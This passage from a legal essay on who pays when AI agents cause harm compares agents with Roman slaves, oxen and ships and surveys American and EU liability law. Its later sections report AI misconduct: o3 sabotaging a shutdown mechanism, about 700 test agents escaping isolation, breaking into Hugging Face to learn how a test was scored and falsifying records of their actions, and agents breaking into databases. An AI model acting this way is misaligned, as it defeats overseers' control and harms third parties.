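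The *Dali* companies have since agreed to a $2.25 billion settlement with the state of Maryland, about fifty times the limit they had requested, though they could eventually get some of it back, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). They would probably not have agreed to this if they had been confident of keeping the limit. Kunzelman's *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (2026) reports that more settlements came just before the civil trial was due to begin in June 2026, and that the judge postponed it.

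Most of the original 54 civil claims have now been settled or withdrawn, with no admission of wrongdoing. On 25 August 2026 the judge, James Bredar, dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic losses. Simpson (2026) explains in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* that Bredar relied on *Robins Dry Dock v Flint*, a 1927 Supreme Court case under which people cannot recover income lost because of damage to somebody else's property. The dockworkers and businesses that lost money when the port closed did not own the bridge. The city can still claim for a damaged water main, and the county can still claim for waterways and shorelines if it proves it has property rights in them. Four claims for damaged cargo also remain.

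The *Robins* rule is separate from the 1851 Act. It excludes certain kinds of loss altogether, so the dockworkers would get nothing from the companies even if the companies' liability had no limit.

Grace Ocean and Synergy are also trying to pass some of the cost on to the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which they sued over what they call a "fatally flawed" ship. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the case, and in October 2026 the companies asked an appeals court to revive it (Law360, *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*).

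### Holmes's theory of descent

Holmes argues that the deodand, the action in rem and the shipowner's limited liability all descend from the surrender of the offending thing, which he traces to vengeance. Under the laws of King Alfred, a dead man's family could take the tree that had killed him. Later, such a tree went to the Crown instead, as a deodand. People found it easier to blame an object if it moved, and Holmes calls a ship "the most living of inanimate things". A fifteenth-century manuscript describes owners forfeiting a ship to the admiral when its motion killed a man at sea. Holmes thinks courts extended the same idea to private claims for damage. The ship was liable whoever was sailing it, and an owner who gave it up owed nothing more.

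The leased *Ticonderoga* is good evidence for this theory, because selling the ship makes little sense if liability depends on the owner's fault. Holmes also cites the rule that sailors lost their wages if the ship was lost, but could claim against any part of it that came ashore, as if the ship itself had owed them the money.

He considers a rival theory, that people first seized things as security for compensation, and rejects it because nobody received compensation in the oldest examples. The Israelites stoned the goring ox, and when an axe killed someone, the Athenians threw it out of their territory.

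Later historians have questioned the theory's account of deodands. Kirton-Darling reports that MacCormack found no definite answer to whether the deodand came from biblical, Greek, Roman or Anglo-Saxon law, and doubted that juries regarded the objects as evil. Sutton thinks the deodand may have begun as compensation and gradually turned into forfeiture. Pervukhin argues that juries created much of the law case by case and that legal writers later tried to find principles in their decisions. If so, the rule about motion is weaker evidence that medieval people thought of moving objects as alive.

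English judges also came to prefer a different explanation of ship arrest. In *The Dictator* (1892), the court treated arrest as originally a way to make the owner appear in court, and held that an owner who appeared could owe more than the ship was worth. This explanation fits the practical advantage of arrest against foreign owners, which Holmes acknowledges. It explains less well why a court would sell the ship of an owner who owes nothing.

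Holmes's theory is weakest on the shipowner's limit. According to Butler, the Commons complained in 1381 that foreign merchants regarded the deodand as a bizarre custom, unknown elsewhere in Europe. Yet it was continental law that let owners abandon the ship and freight, so the limit can hardly have come from the deodand. Holmes could reply that both came from an older practice of surrender, but his evidence is mostly that the rules resemble each other. A simpler explanation is that merchants who shared the cost of a voyage wanted to risk only what they had put into it.

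### Is the limit still justified?

Congress adopted the limit in 1851 because of the argument that investors should risk only what they put into a venture. That argument was stronger then than it is now. An owner could not contact a ship for months at a time, so unlimited liability would have made him pay for decisions he could not influence. Losing one ship was costly, and a claim for several times its value could ruin him. American owners also had to compete with foreign owners whose laws limited their liability.

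Today an owner can speak to the captain by satellite and buy insurance against claims. Investors can also protect the rest of their property by holding the ship through a limited company. Insurance also makes the American limit look worse, because the Supreme Court held in *The City of Norwich* (1886) that an owner's insurance on the ship itself is not part of the fund that pays claimants. If a ship worth $50 million sinks, its owner can collect $50 million from the insurer, while people whose property it destroyed share only the value of the wreck and the freight.

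The best remaining argument for a limit is that insurers can offer cover more cheaply if they know the most they will have to pay. That does not justify basing the limit on the value of the wreck, which nobody knows in advance. Many other countries follow a 1976 convention that bases the limit on tonnage. An American owner has a lower limit after a sinking, but the limits in those countries are much harder to break, because the victim has to show that the owner intended the loss or was reckless and knew that it would probably happen.

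A limit based on value also favours owners of cheap ships. An old tanker worth $5 million can spill as much oil as a new one worth $100 million, but if both keep their value after the accident, the old tanker's owner has a limit one-twentieth as high. Tonnage is a better guide than value to how much harm a ship can do.

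## What the comparison of AI agents with slaves and animals assumes

The old rules are a useful guide to AI agents only if the situations are alike in the ways that matter for liability. The argument for using them has three premises:

1. An AI agent, like a slave or an ox, chooses its own acts but is property in law.
2. Somebody identifiable owns it, profits from it and can restrain it.
3. A rule that divided the risk well between owners and outsiders in the old cases will also divide it well for AI agents.

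The claim that AI agents are property is fairly secure for now. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects, so only people and companies, such as owners, makers or users, can be liable for the harm AI does. The claim that an agent "chooses" is more contentious, but the comparison requires only that the agent take a course of action that nobody specified and that its owner could not reliably predict. An ox meets that test, so an AI agent can meet it without being conscious.

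### Delegation under uncertainty

Heine and Quintavalla offer the most persuasive version of the argument, because it does not require AI agents to resemble people. They call the Roman master's difficulty in supervising his slaves "agency under structural uncertainty". A firm with an AI purchasing agent has the same difficulty, since it would lose most of the agent's benefit if it had to approve every order. In both cases the law has to divide the risk between the person who delegated the work and the outsiders who deal with the delegate. On this view, the slave's humanity affects which incentives the law can use, but the basic problem is the same. They cite the company as evidence that law can allocate risk effectively even when the entity involved has no human body.

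Their main lesson from Roman law is that several remedies can exist side by side, with lawmakers adding more as needs change. They do not think it is a blueprint. They also think the best starting point depends on whom a legislature most wants to protect. A legislature that wants owners to experiment will begin with limited liability, while one that puts outsiders first will begin with unlimited liability.

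The comparison assumes that the old rules divided risk well, which is open to doubt. Praetors and jurists generally came from the slave-owning class, and noxal surrender left victims to bear any damage above the slave's value. The rules' long survival shows that owners could tolerate them and that traders kept dealing with slaves, but it is poor evidence that the rules were fair to victims. Roman masters also had no liability insurance. A limit that protected them from ruin may be unnecessary for a firm that can insure against harm by its AI agents at a tolerable price.

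Heine and Quintavalla's Roman evidence is also mostly about contracts, so it helps more with the supplier's claim for the price of the excess stock than with the claim of the company whose database the agent corrupted.

### Slaves were people

A master could influence a slave by punishing him or by letting him save towards his freedom, which gave the slave a reason to avoid debts that would use up his savings. Heine and Quintavalla concede that praetors could consider how their remedies would affect slaves' behaviour, and that such incentives would not work on an AI system itself.

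Kolt finds a similar problem in modern agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else. That law relies on rewards, supervision and penalties. AI agents do not by default value money or liberty, and giving them such motives could make matters worse. An agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the firm, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Rewards also do not address a common cause of harm by AI agents, which is incompetence at an unfamiliar task rather than the disloyalty often behind harm by human agents. Supervision is hard too, because AI agents can work faster than people can check what they do.

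The reply is that the old rules worked mostly by influencing the owner. A promise of freedom could not motivate an ox, but making its owner pay for the harm it caused gave him a reason to build a gate. Similarly, a firm that must pay for its purchasing agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent and limit its spending. But this works only if whoever pays can change how the agent behaves, as a Roman master usually could with a slave. With an AI agent, one company may be able to retrain the model while another sets the permissions, so the reply depends on the premise that a single owner controls the agent.

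Roman law also required the slave to have done something wrong, so a master owed nothing for a blameless accident. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour" could replace fault for AI, but unpredictability is a poor substitute. An agent that finds an ingenious way to undercut a rival may surprise its deployer without wronging anybody. Abusive messages sent to strangers wrong them even if the deployer could have predicted that the agent would send them.

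A better question is whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. A human buyer who broke into another company's database and corrupted it plainly would have. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, similarly argue that people should not get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

Chesterman (2026) also raises a moral objection in *From Slaves to Synths?*. He accepts that a legislature could create something like the peculium today, but thinks "long discarded laws associated with slavery" are a weak argument for doing so. He warns that comparing the recognition of machines as persons with the emancipation of slaves is "powerful but perilous", because equating AI with oppressed people risks trivialising the achievement of human rights.

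A rule's origin does not determine whether it works, and one can study how Roman jurists treated a slave with two owners without approving of slavery. But Chesterman's objection does limit what the study can prove. Anyone who wants a fund or a liability cap for AI agents should be able to defend it by its effects on firms and victims. Roman law has no authority of its own on that question, but it can provide worked examples of awkward cases, such as several victims competing for one slave.

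The objection would become much stronger if AI systems counted as persons. Alexander and colleagues think current systems should remain objects, but they tentatively argue that the law would be more coherent if it recognised some future, very humanlike systems as persons. They regard slavery as a warning against a compromise between the two, because the law treated slaves as persons in some respects and as objects in others, which produced severe contradictions. Handing a system recognised as a person over to the victim would be open to the same objection as handing over a slave.

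### Employees instead of slaves

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, rejects the comparison with slaves, arguing that it adds nothing to the legal analysis that the relationship between employer and employee does not already provide, and that the history of slavery alienates the public. Lior proposes that the principal pay for the harm an AI agent does, without the victim having to prove carelessness. The agent has no money of its own, and the principal is the one who can train it, insure against its mistakes and decide how much to use it.

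One advantage of strict liability over negligence is that it discourages firms from using an agent too much. Suppose a purchasing agent earns a firm $15,000 a year but causes strangers an average of $20,000 in damage a year, even when the firm takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so it keeps using the agent even though the agent does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for the damage, so it would switch the agent off.

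An employer is not normally liable for what employees do for their own purposes. Lior sees no equivalent for AI agents, because they have no private lives. They are more likely to cause harm through "excessive loyalty", by taking extreme measures to finish a task. For example, a purchasing agent might break into the database to find out a competitor's prices. Under Lior's approach, the firm would owe the whole $1,000,000.

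Heine and Quintavalla draw a different lesson from the Roman rules on shop managers. They suggest that an owner might be liable only for the tasks the AI is supposed to perform, and that liability for anything else might shift, at most, to the producer or programmer. But those Roman rules covered only contracts, and a master faced noxal actions for his slave's delicts whatever the slave's job was. So for the database company's claim, Lior's proposal is closer to Roman law, except that the firm could not limit its loss by surrendering the agent.

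Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt warns that if this law is applied too simply to AI agents, operators could reduce their liability by giving up control. A firm that let its agent place orders unchecked would be in a better legal position than one that reviewed the orders.

Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. This removes the reward for carelessness, but these may be different parties. Suppose a small firm gives its agent unnecessary access, while a wealthy developer has tested the model thoroughly. The firm could have prevented the harm more easily, but the developer can better afford to pay. If developers always paid because they were richer, deployers would have less reason to set permissions carefully.

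### Who is the master of an AI agent?

A Roman master usually owned the slave, profited from his work and could give him orders or remove him from his job. In the purchasing-agent case, several parties share these powers:

| | Developer | Deployer (the firm) | User (the firm's employee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns | The model weights | The account the agent spends from | Nothing |
| Gains | Fees for use of the model | Cheaper purchasing | Less routine work |
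| Can change the agent's behaviour by | Retraining the model | Setting permissions and standing instructions | Rewording the task |
| Can stop the agent by | Cutting off access to the model | Switching off the instance | Cancelling the task |

Kolt calls this a "many hands" problem. The table simplifies the problem, because another company may have built the agent and sold it to the firm. Agents can also create other agents to help them, or hire people.

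Roman law also dealt with divided control, but its answers differed. The victim of a lent slave's delict sued the owner, whereas people who had contracted with a slave captain could sue whoever was running the ship, even if that person had only hired it. The comparison therefore does not show who should be liable for the purchasing agent. It could be the developer, because it owns the weights, or the firm, because it runs the agent.

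Looking at what went wrong is more helpful. The firm may have told the agent never to run out of stock and set no limit on orders other than the $200,000 in the account. In that case the firm could easily have prevented the excessive order, and only the firm knew how much stock it could sell. Or the developer may have updated the model overnight, and the new version may have mistaken single items for cases of twelve, which the firm could hardly have foreseen.

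The supplier does not need to know which of these happened. It sues the firm on the contract, and the firm can try to recover its loss from the developer, though the agent's terms of use may prevent this. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. Similar terms could leave the firm with the whole loss even if the developer's update caused it.

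Such terms do not bind the database company, which never agreed to them. Its difficulty is finding out whom to blame. The firm may have given the agent more network access than it needed, and the developer may have released the model even though it had got round security barriers in tests. Lior would treat both as principals and make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either and leave them to divide it.

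In one of Lior's examples, a security robot runs over an infant at a shopping mall. The mall is the natural principal if it owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it. But if the designer knew of a fault and failed to update the software, the designer is liable too.

Suppose a court finds the firm 60 per cent responsible for the damaged database and the developer 40 per cent, and the firm has only $300,000:

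| | Firm pays | Developer pays | Database company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its own share | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $300,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when the firm cannot pay in full, because the developer must cover the shortfall. Developers would then have a reason to check their customers or require them to carry insurance. They would probably also charge more, so careful deployers would pay for part of the harm that careless ones cause.

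Lior wants courts to identify the principal case by case, according to who could supervise and direct the agent, and opposes naming one in advance by statute. This is flexible, but it gives up part of the advantage of strict liability. The database company would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to find out who controlled what, and the firm and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

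### Open weights and abandoned agents

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. They can't retrain the downloaded copies, monitor them or cut off access to them. If the firm runs its purchasing agent on a downloaded model and its own computers, the firm has almost all the powers in the table. It then resembles a Roman master more closely than a firm that pays for access to the developer's model does.

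The developer of an open model is more like the seller of a slave. The aediles' edict on sales required Roman sellers to disclose a slave's diseases and defects, and whether he was still subject to a noxal action. A developer that publishes weights could have a comparable duty to disclose dangerous behaviour it found in testing, even though it cannot control what people do with the model later.

The assumption that an agent has an identifiable owner fails if someone rents a server anonymously, starts an agent with enough money to keep paying the rent, and disappears. Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, compares such agents to space junk, "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten". The hosting company could shut the agent down but may not know what the agent is doing. The victim has nobody to sue, and a rule that makes owners pay gives an owner who expects to stay anonymous little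 incentive to prevent harm.

Hackers create a similar gap. Lior regards a hacker who takes over an agent as its principal. But hackers are hard to find, so Lior would hold the designer, programmer or manufacturer liable for failing to prevent the attack. This proposal is less convincing for an open model, because whoever downloaded it may have removed the developer's safeguards.

The owner is easiest to identify when an agent does harm during testing, because a company that tests its own agent is developer, deployer and user at once, so ownership is not split. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have intensified debate about who is responsible when AI agents do harm before commercial release.

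### Who pays under current law

Some American states have passed laws so that an AI system cannot itself be held liable. Alexander and colleagues cite Utah's H.B. 249 (2024), which denies AI legal personhood. Idaho and North Dakota passed similar laws in 2022 and 2023. Chesterman warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. The state laws rule out that argument, but they do not determine which person or company should pay.

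American courts have been dividing responsibility under ordinary tort law. One case that Alexander and colleagues discuss, *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), arose from a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system. The jury held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The firm could still argue that it took reasonable care, that the damage to the database was unforeseeable or that the developer was more to blame. AB 316 does not impose strict liability, so the database company would still have to establish negligence or some other ground of liability. A Roman owner also could not escape liability by proving that his slave had acted alone, but such proof did let him surrender the slave instead of paying.

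The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, it has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must adopt it into national law by that date, and some have been slow. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's implementing bill had not yet reached parliament.

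The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer is liable, even without fault, if a defect in its product causes harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A company that sells another company's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. A developer can be liable if its defective model is part of another company's agent, and a company that substantially modifies a product can also be liable. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A firm that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive.

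Januschewsky explains that a manufacturer can also be liable after the sale for a faulty update or a missing security update, for as long as it controls the software. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

The new directive also removes one form of bounded liability. Under the 1985 rules, member states could cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new directive also drops the €500 that victims of property damage previously had to bear themselves.

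Its main limitation is the kind of harm it covers. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used for professional purposes. As ActuIA points out, it does not cover lost money. Neither incident in the purchasing-agent case would qualify, because the supplier is claiming a debt and the database company is claiming for business data. If the agent had instead destroyed someone's family photographs because of a defect in the model, that person could claim from the developer.

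A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped the database company. It would have covered claims that depend on fault, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The database company would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

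The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps it left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the centrist parties allied with the Commission's president disagreed about reviving AI liability rules. For now, the database company would have to claim under the national law of a member state, which usually means proving fault.

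## Surrendering an AI agent after it does harm

A Roman owner who surrendered a slave gave up one person and lost that person's labor. A firm that wanted to surrender its purchasing agent to the database company would first have to decide what to hand over. It could be the instance that corrupted the database, along with its memory. It could be the model weights, which only the developer has. Or it could be the agent's accounts, with the $200,000 for purchases, and its records of suppliers and prices. The firm or the developer could also delete or disable the agent and hand over nothing.

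Roman surrender did four things at once. The victim received something valuable, had the satisfaction of getting hold of the offender, and could prevent further harm, while the owner could lose no more than the slave. None of the modern versions does all four:

| | Compensates the victim | Satisfies the victim | Removes the danger | Limits the owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over the instance | Hardly at all | Perhaps a little | No, because other instances run on the same weights | Yes, to almost nothing |
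| Handing over the weights and keeping no copy | Yes, perhaps thousands of times over | Probably | Only if the victim does not run the model | Only if the harm exceeds the model's value |
| Handing over the accounts and data | Up to their value | As much as money can | No | Yes, to their value |
| Deleting every copy | No | Perhaps | Yes | No, if the owner must pay damages as well |

### A copy costs too little and the weights cost too much

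Stichus was worth 30 and killed mules worth 50, so surrendering him cost his owner 30 and gave the neighbour 30. With software, the owner's loss (L) and the victim's gain (G) can be very different. An owner who cares only about money will surrender the agent whenever L is less than the damage (D), leaving the victim with a loss of D − G.

Suppose a replacement instance costs the firm $500 to set up, the firm has spent $40,000 adapting the agent to its own suppliers, and the developer's model is worth $2 billion. The damage to the database is $1,000,000.

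| What the owner may surrender | Owner's loss (L) | Victim's gain (G) | Owner's choice | Loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | $500 | $0 | Surrender | $1,000,000 |
| The firm's adaptations and records, with no copy kept | $40,000 | $2,000 | Surrender | $998,000 |
| The weights, with no copy kept | $2 billion | Up to $2 billion | Pay the damages | $0 |

The instance is worthless to the database company, which could rent the same model itself. If the firm could end its liability by handing over the instance, it would have almost no reason to be careful. With a one-in-fifty chance of the accident each year, it would expect to lose only $10 a year, so it would turn down an $11 safeguard even though the expected damage is $20,000.

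A right to surrender the weights would protect a developer from almost no liability, unlike a right to surrender an instance, which would protect the owner from nearly all of it. A developer would pay $1,000,000 in damages rather than give up a $2 billion model, so the right would limit its liability only when the harm exceeded $2 billion. The Roman limit could work because a slave's price was substantial but not vastly greater than the harm he might do.

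The cost of the firm's own adaptations falls between these extremes, but the database company has little use for another firm's supplier records, which may also contain other companies' confidential prices. Surrender would cost the firm $40,000 and give the database company $2,000, wasting $38,000. Both would be better off if the firm paid $20,000 in cash and kept its records.

The developer could instead give the victim a copy of the weights and keep the original. If the developer has already published the weights, the copy is worthless. If the weights are secret, the victim could sell the copy to a rival for far more than the value of the damage, and the rival would then have a model that has already done harm.

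Copying also makes cheating easier. A Roman owner who dishonestly got rid of a slave owed the full damages, and his neighbours might notice if the slave was still in the house. A firm could keep a copy of a surrendered agent on any computer, and the victim would be unlikely to find it.

### Robots, funded accounts and unique agents

Surrender works better when the thing that did the harm exists in only one place. Suppose a security robot worth $60,000 does $100,000 of damage to a shop. If its owner hands it over, the owner loses $60,000, and the shopkeeper can sell the robot for about that much and bears the other $40,000. The loss is divided much as it was with Stichus. But if the fault is in the software, every other robot of the same model is still dangerous.

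Money also has the same value to both sides. If the firm signs over the agent's account, the database company gains the $200,000 that the firm loses. The money alone then penalizes the firm and compensates the database company, and it makes no difference whether the firm hands over the agent too.

An agent may also be valuable because of what it has learned. A trading agent that has spent years learning from one firm's trades, and exists in a single copy, might be worth $300,000 to its owner and nearly as much to a buyer. But *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) points out that when a system develops unusual behaviour through its own learning, the good and bad parts may be connected. A victim who received the trading agent might have to retrain it before using it safely, and could lose some of its valuable skill in the process.

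### Which agent did it?

Before anyone can surrender an agent, a court has to know whose agent it was and which agent did the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link between an AI system's act and the human behind it "thin" identity, and what separates one agent from another "thick" identity.

A story set in 2030 illustrates the problem. Someone accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models that examined the router no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved one of the connections.

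Thin identity matters because a victim who cannot connect the agent to a person has nobody to sue. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities. Owners have a reason to resist it, because even a careful user risks liability for what an agent does. Most users would therefore prefer their agents to be hard to trace, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a human identity.

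Thick identity is harder, as Arbel and colleagues show with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only Anna is also useless, because she will happily confess to whatever Betty does. In that case, the law should treat them as one agent. By the same reasoning, it should group AI instances by the goals they share, and these groups may not match the boundaries between models, companies or computers.

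A Roman court could avoid this problem because each slave had one body. A modern court can mostly avoid it too when awarding compensation. Once it knows that the firm is responsible for the damage to the database, it can order the firm to pay without deciding which instance did it. Thick identity becomes necessary if the law is used to take the offending agent away or change its behaviour through threats.

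Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to influence agents directly, because owners cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. They compare this to a shop employee going on a killing spree, where it would be perverse if the law could hold only the employer liable. The comparison is weak because an employee already has money and liberty to lose, while an AI agent has no property unless the law gives it some. They therefore propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run.

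An agent also might not treat the loss of one instance as a loss. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. If other agents behave similarly, the threat of deleting one instance among thousands would deter them less than the threat of deleting every instance.

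The Roman rule on a slave's death would work badly if courts applied it to instances of an AI agent. A noxal claim normally ended if the slave died before the parties joined issue. Owners could not easily use this rule to escape a loss, because they lost the slave's value when he died. An instance typically stops running when its task is finished, at no cost to anyone, so the claim might end before the victim had discovered the damage.

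A noxal claim also followed the slave to a new owner. Suppose the firm sells its purchasing business, and the buyer keeps the agent's memory and instructions but connects them to a newer model. The buyer could argue that this is a new agent, so the old claim has ended. If a court agreed, any owner could escape claims over an agent's past harms by updating its model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

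METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, built on several models, on cybersecurity tasks. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored.

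Thin identity was easy to establish, because OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test. Telling the agents apart was much harder. They gave themselves pseudonyms, and some shared a task with other agents, which they called duplicates. One agent succeeded an earlier one and took a similar name.

Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly because they needed AI agents to read the enormous records, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, but all the falsification they found was small in scale. METR was not trying to assign legal blame, so a court deciding which agents caused which losses would probably need to do even more work, and for many incidents the investigation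 would cost more than the harm.

The Roman rule on group thefts shows why counting agents is a poor basis for liability. Suppose a statute imposed a penalty of $10,000 for each agent that joined a break-in. The owner of the 700 agents would owe $7,000,000. Under the praetor's edict, which limited the victim's recovery to what a single free thief would owe, the penalty would be $10,000. This limit is reasonable in one respect, because the number of instances is partly a technical choice, and one company might use seven agents for work that another divides among 700. But the size of the group can also make the harm worse. METR found that the agents reached some of their goals only by working together.

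Compensation for the actual loss avoids this difficulty, because Hugging Face's loss is the same however many agents caused it. A right to surrender the agents would bring it back. An owner who had not known of the attack could hand over 700 nearly worthless instances and owe nothing more. Many of the runs had also ended by early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut the agents out. If the Roman rule on death applied, the claims over those agents would have ended when the runs did.

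The jurists' rule on under-slaves looks more promising, because some of the agents directed others. If a slave who captained a ship ordered a sailor under him to do damage, the owner had to surrender the captain or pay. In the days before the attack, one agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided and passed on. METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator.

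But the captain answered for the sailor because the sailor belonged to the captain's peculium. Nobody at OpenAI had put the coordinator in charge of the other agents, so it was more like a slave who talks his fellow slaves into a theft. Other coordinators had also become more active by the time of the attack. Surrendering this one agent would have left out most of those responsible. The under-slave rule fits cases where one agent starts others to help it, as with the assistant and its seventeen copies. A court could then hold that agent, and so its owner, responsible for the whole group.

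Removing the 700 agents would not have removed the danger either. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. New instances of the same models might well do the same in similar conditions. But one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

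The harm depended on the test conditions as well as the models' weights. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and a shared system let them notice one another. Correcting those faults would cost far less than destroying the models. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers did not have access to the main model involved. Withdrawing a model this way can prevent further harm, but it does not compensate Hugging Face.

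### Ordering a company to delete its model

American regulators can already make a company delete its model, although nobody else receives it. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete personal data and any algorithms derived from it. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, this was the start of a new remedy called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes a 2021 settlement that gave the company Everalbum ninety days to destroy models it had built with illegally collected user data.

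Both orders dealt with companies that had obtained data wrongfully, not with systems that had harmed anyone. The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which Mintz also covers, is closer to the problem of harmful agents because it concerned an allegedly harmful use of AI.

Deleting an AI agent is more like the stoning of the ox in Exodus than like noxal surrender. It removes the danger and deprives the owner of something valuable, but gives the victim nothing. It also doesn't limit the owner's liability, because the victim can still claim damages.

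Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, objects that deleting a model wastes valuable work, and suggests releasing it to the public instead. Public release is closer to the deodand, which the Crown took and was supposed to use for charity. It might be sensible for a harmless model built on improperly collected data, if release did not expose the data. It would be a bad remedy for an agent that breaks into databases, because anyone could then run the agent.

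The FTC now seems less inclined to order deletion. In Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, FTC commissioner Mark Meador did not rule out such orders, but said that people regard them as "the more extreme measures" and that a remedy has to solve the problem. Krawiec reports in *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that the FTC also set aside its own final order against the AI company Rytr in December 2025, partly because it thought the order too burdensome.

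Courts might also order an agent's deletion, which Lemley and Casey call the "robot death penalty". They would consider it if a robot keeps causing unjustified harm and nobody can stop the harm, either because nobody understands how the robot works or because the harm is inseparable from its programming. They think a court could probably order this over the owner's objection, since courts already order the killing of dogs that repeatedly attack people and the shutdown of unreasonably dangerous machines.

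Lemley and Casey think it would make no sense to shut down one robot while others keep running the same code, unless the fault is confined to that robot, as with a manufacturing defect. A shutdown order therefore usually has to cover every copy of the code. Because this is a severe remedy, they would use it only on strong evidence that the system does more harm than good and that no milder measure would work.

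An order against all the code can also hurt people who had no part in the case. Suppose the developer's model runs purchasing agents for 5,000 firms, and only one agent has corrupted a database. Deleting the model would deprive the 4,999 other firms of their agents because of a $1,000,000 loss that none of them caused. Lemley and Casey say that courts generally cannot take property from people outside the lawsuit without giving them a chance to object. They think an "upgrade" meant to disable a product customers already own would go too far.

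A milder remedy is to return the system to a version that worked and correct it from there. If the purchasing agent began to misbehave after the developer updated the model overnight, restoring the previous version would remove the danger for all 5,000 firms at little cost. No Roman owner could restore a slave or an ox to an earlier state. Because software can be restored, surrender and destruction are much harder to justify as ways of preventing harm.

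### The victim's satisfaction

Victims may want more than compensation and safety. In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) imagines a society in which a generous fund quickly pays everyone injured by a car. The victims lose no money, but they may still feel frustrated because the driver simply walks away. Mulligan thinks the law should also try to give victims satisfaction, by which she means restoring their standing in relation to whoever wronged them.

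Mulligan argues that a robot can be the proper target of this feeling. In her example, a gardening robot that learns from experience starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. Other robots of the same type behave normally, and its makers cannot explain what went wrong. Mulligan considers the robot itself the cause of the damage, as a dog is when it bites a postman. She suggests that the most satisfying outcome might be noxal surrender, after which the victim could use the robot or smash it with a baseball bat.

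This revives what Holmes thought was the original purpose of surrender. But the evidence Mulligan cites on revenge is mixed. One study found that revenge satisfied people when the offender understood why he was suffering. Another found that punishing an offender could prolong people's anger by keeping him in their thoughts. A robot may be unable to acknowledge its wrong in a way people would accept, so Mulligan wants the acknowledgement to come from an official or public process.

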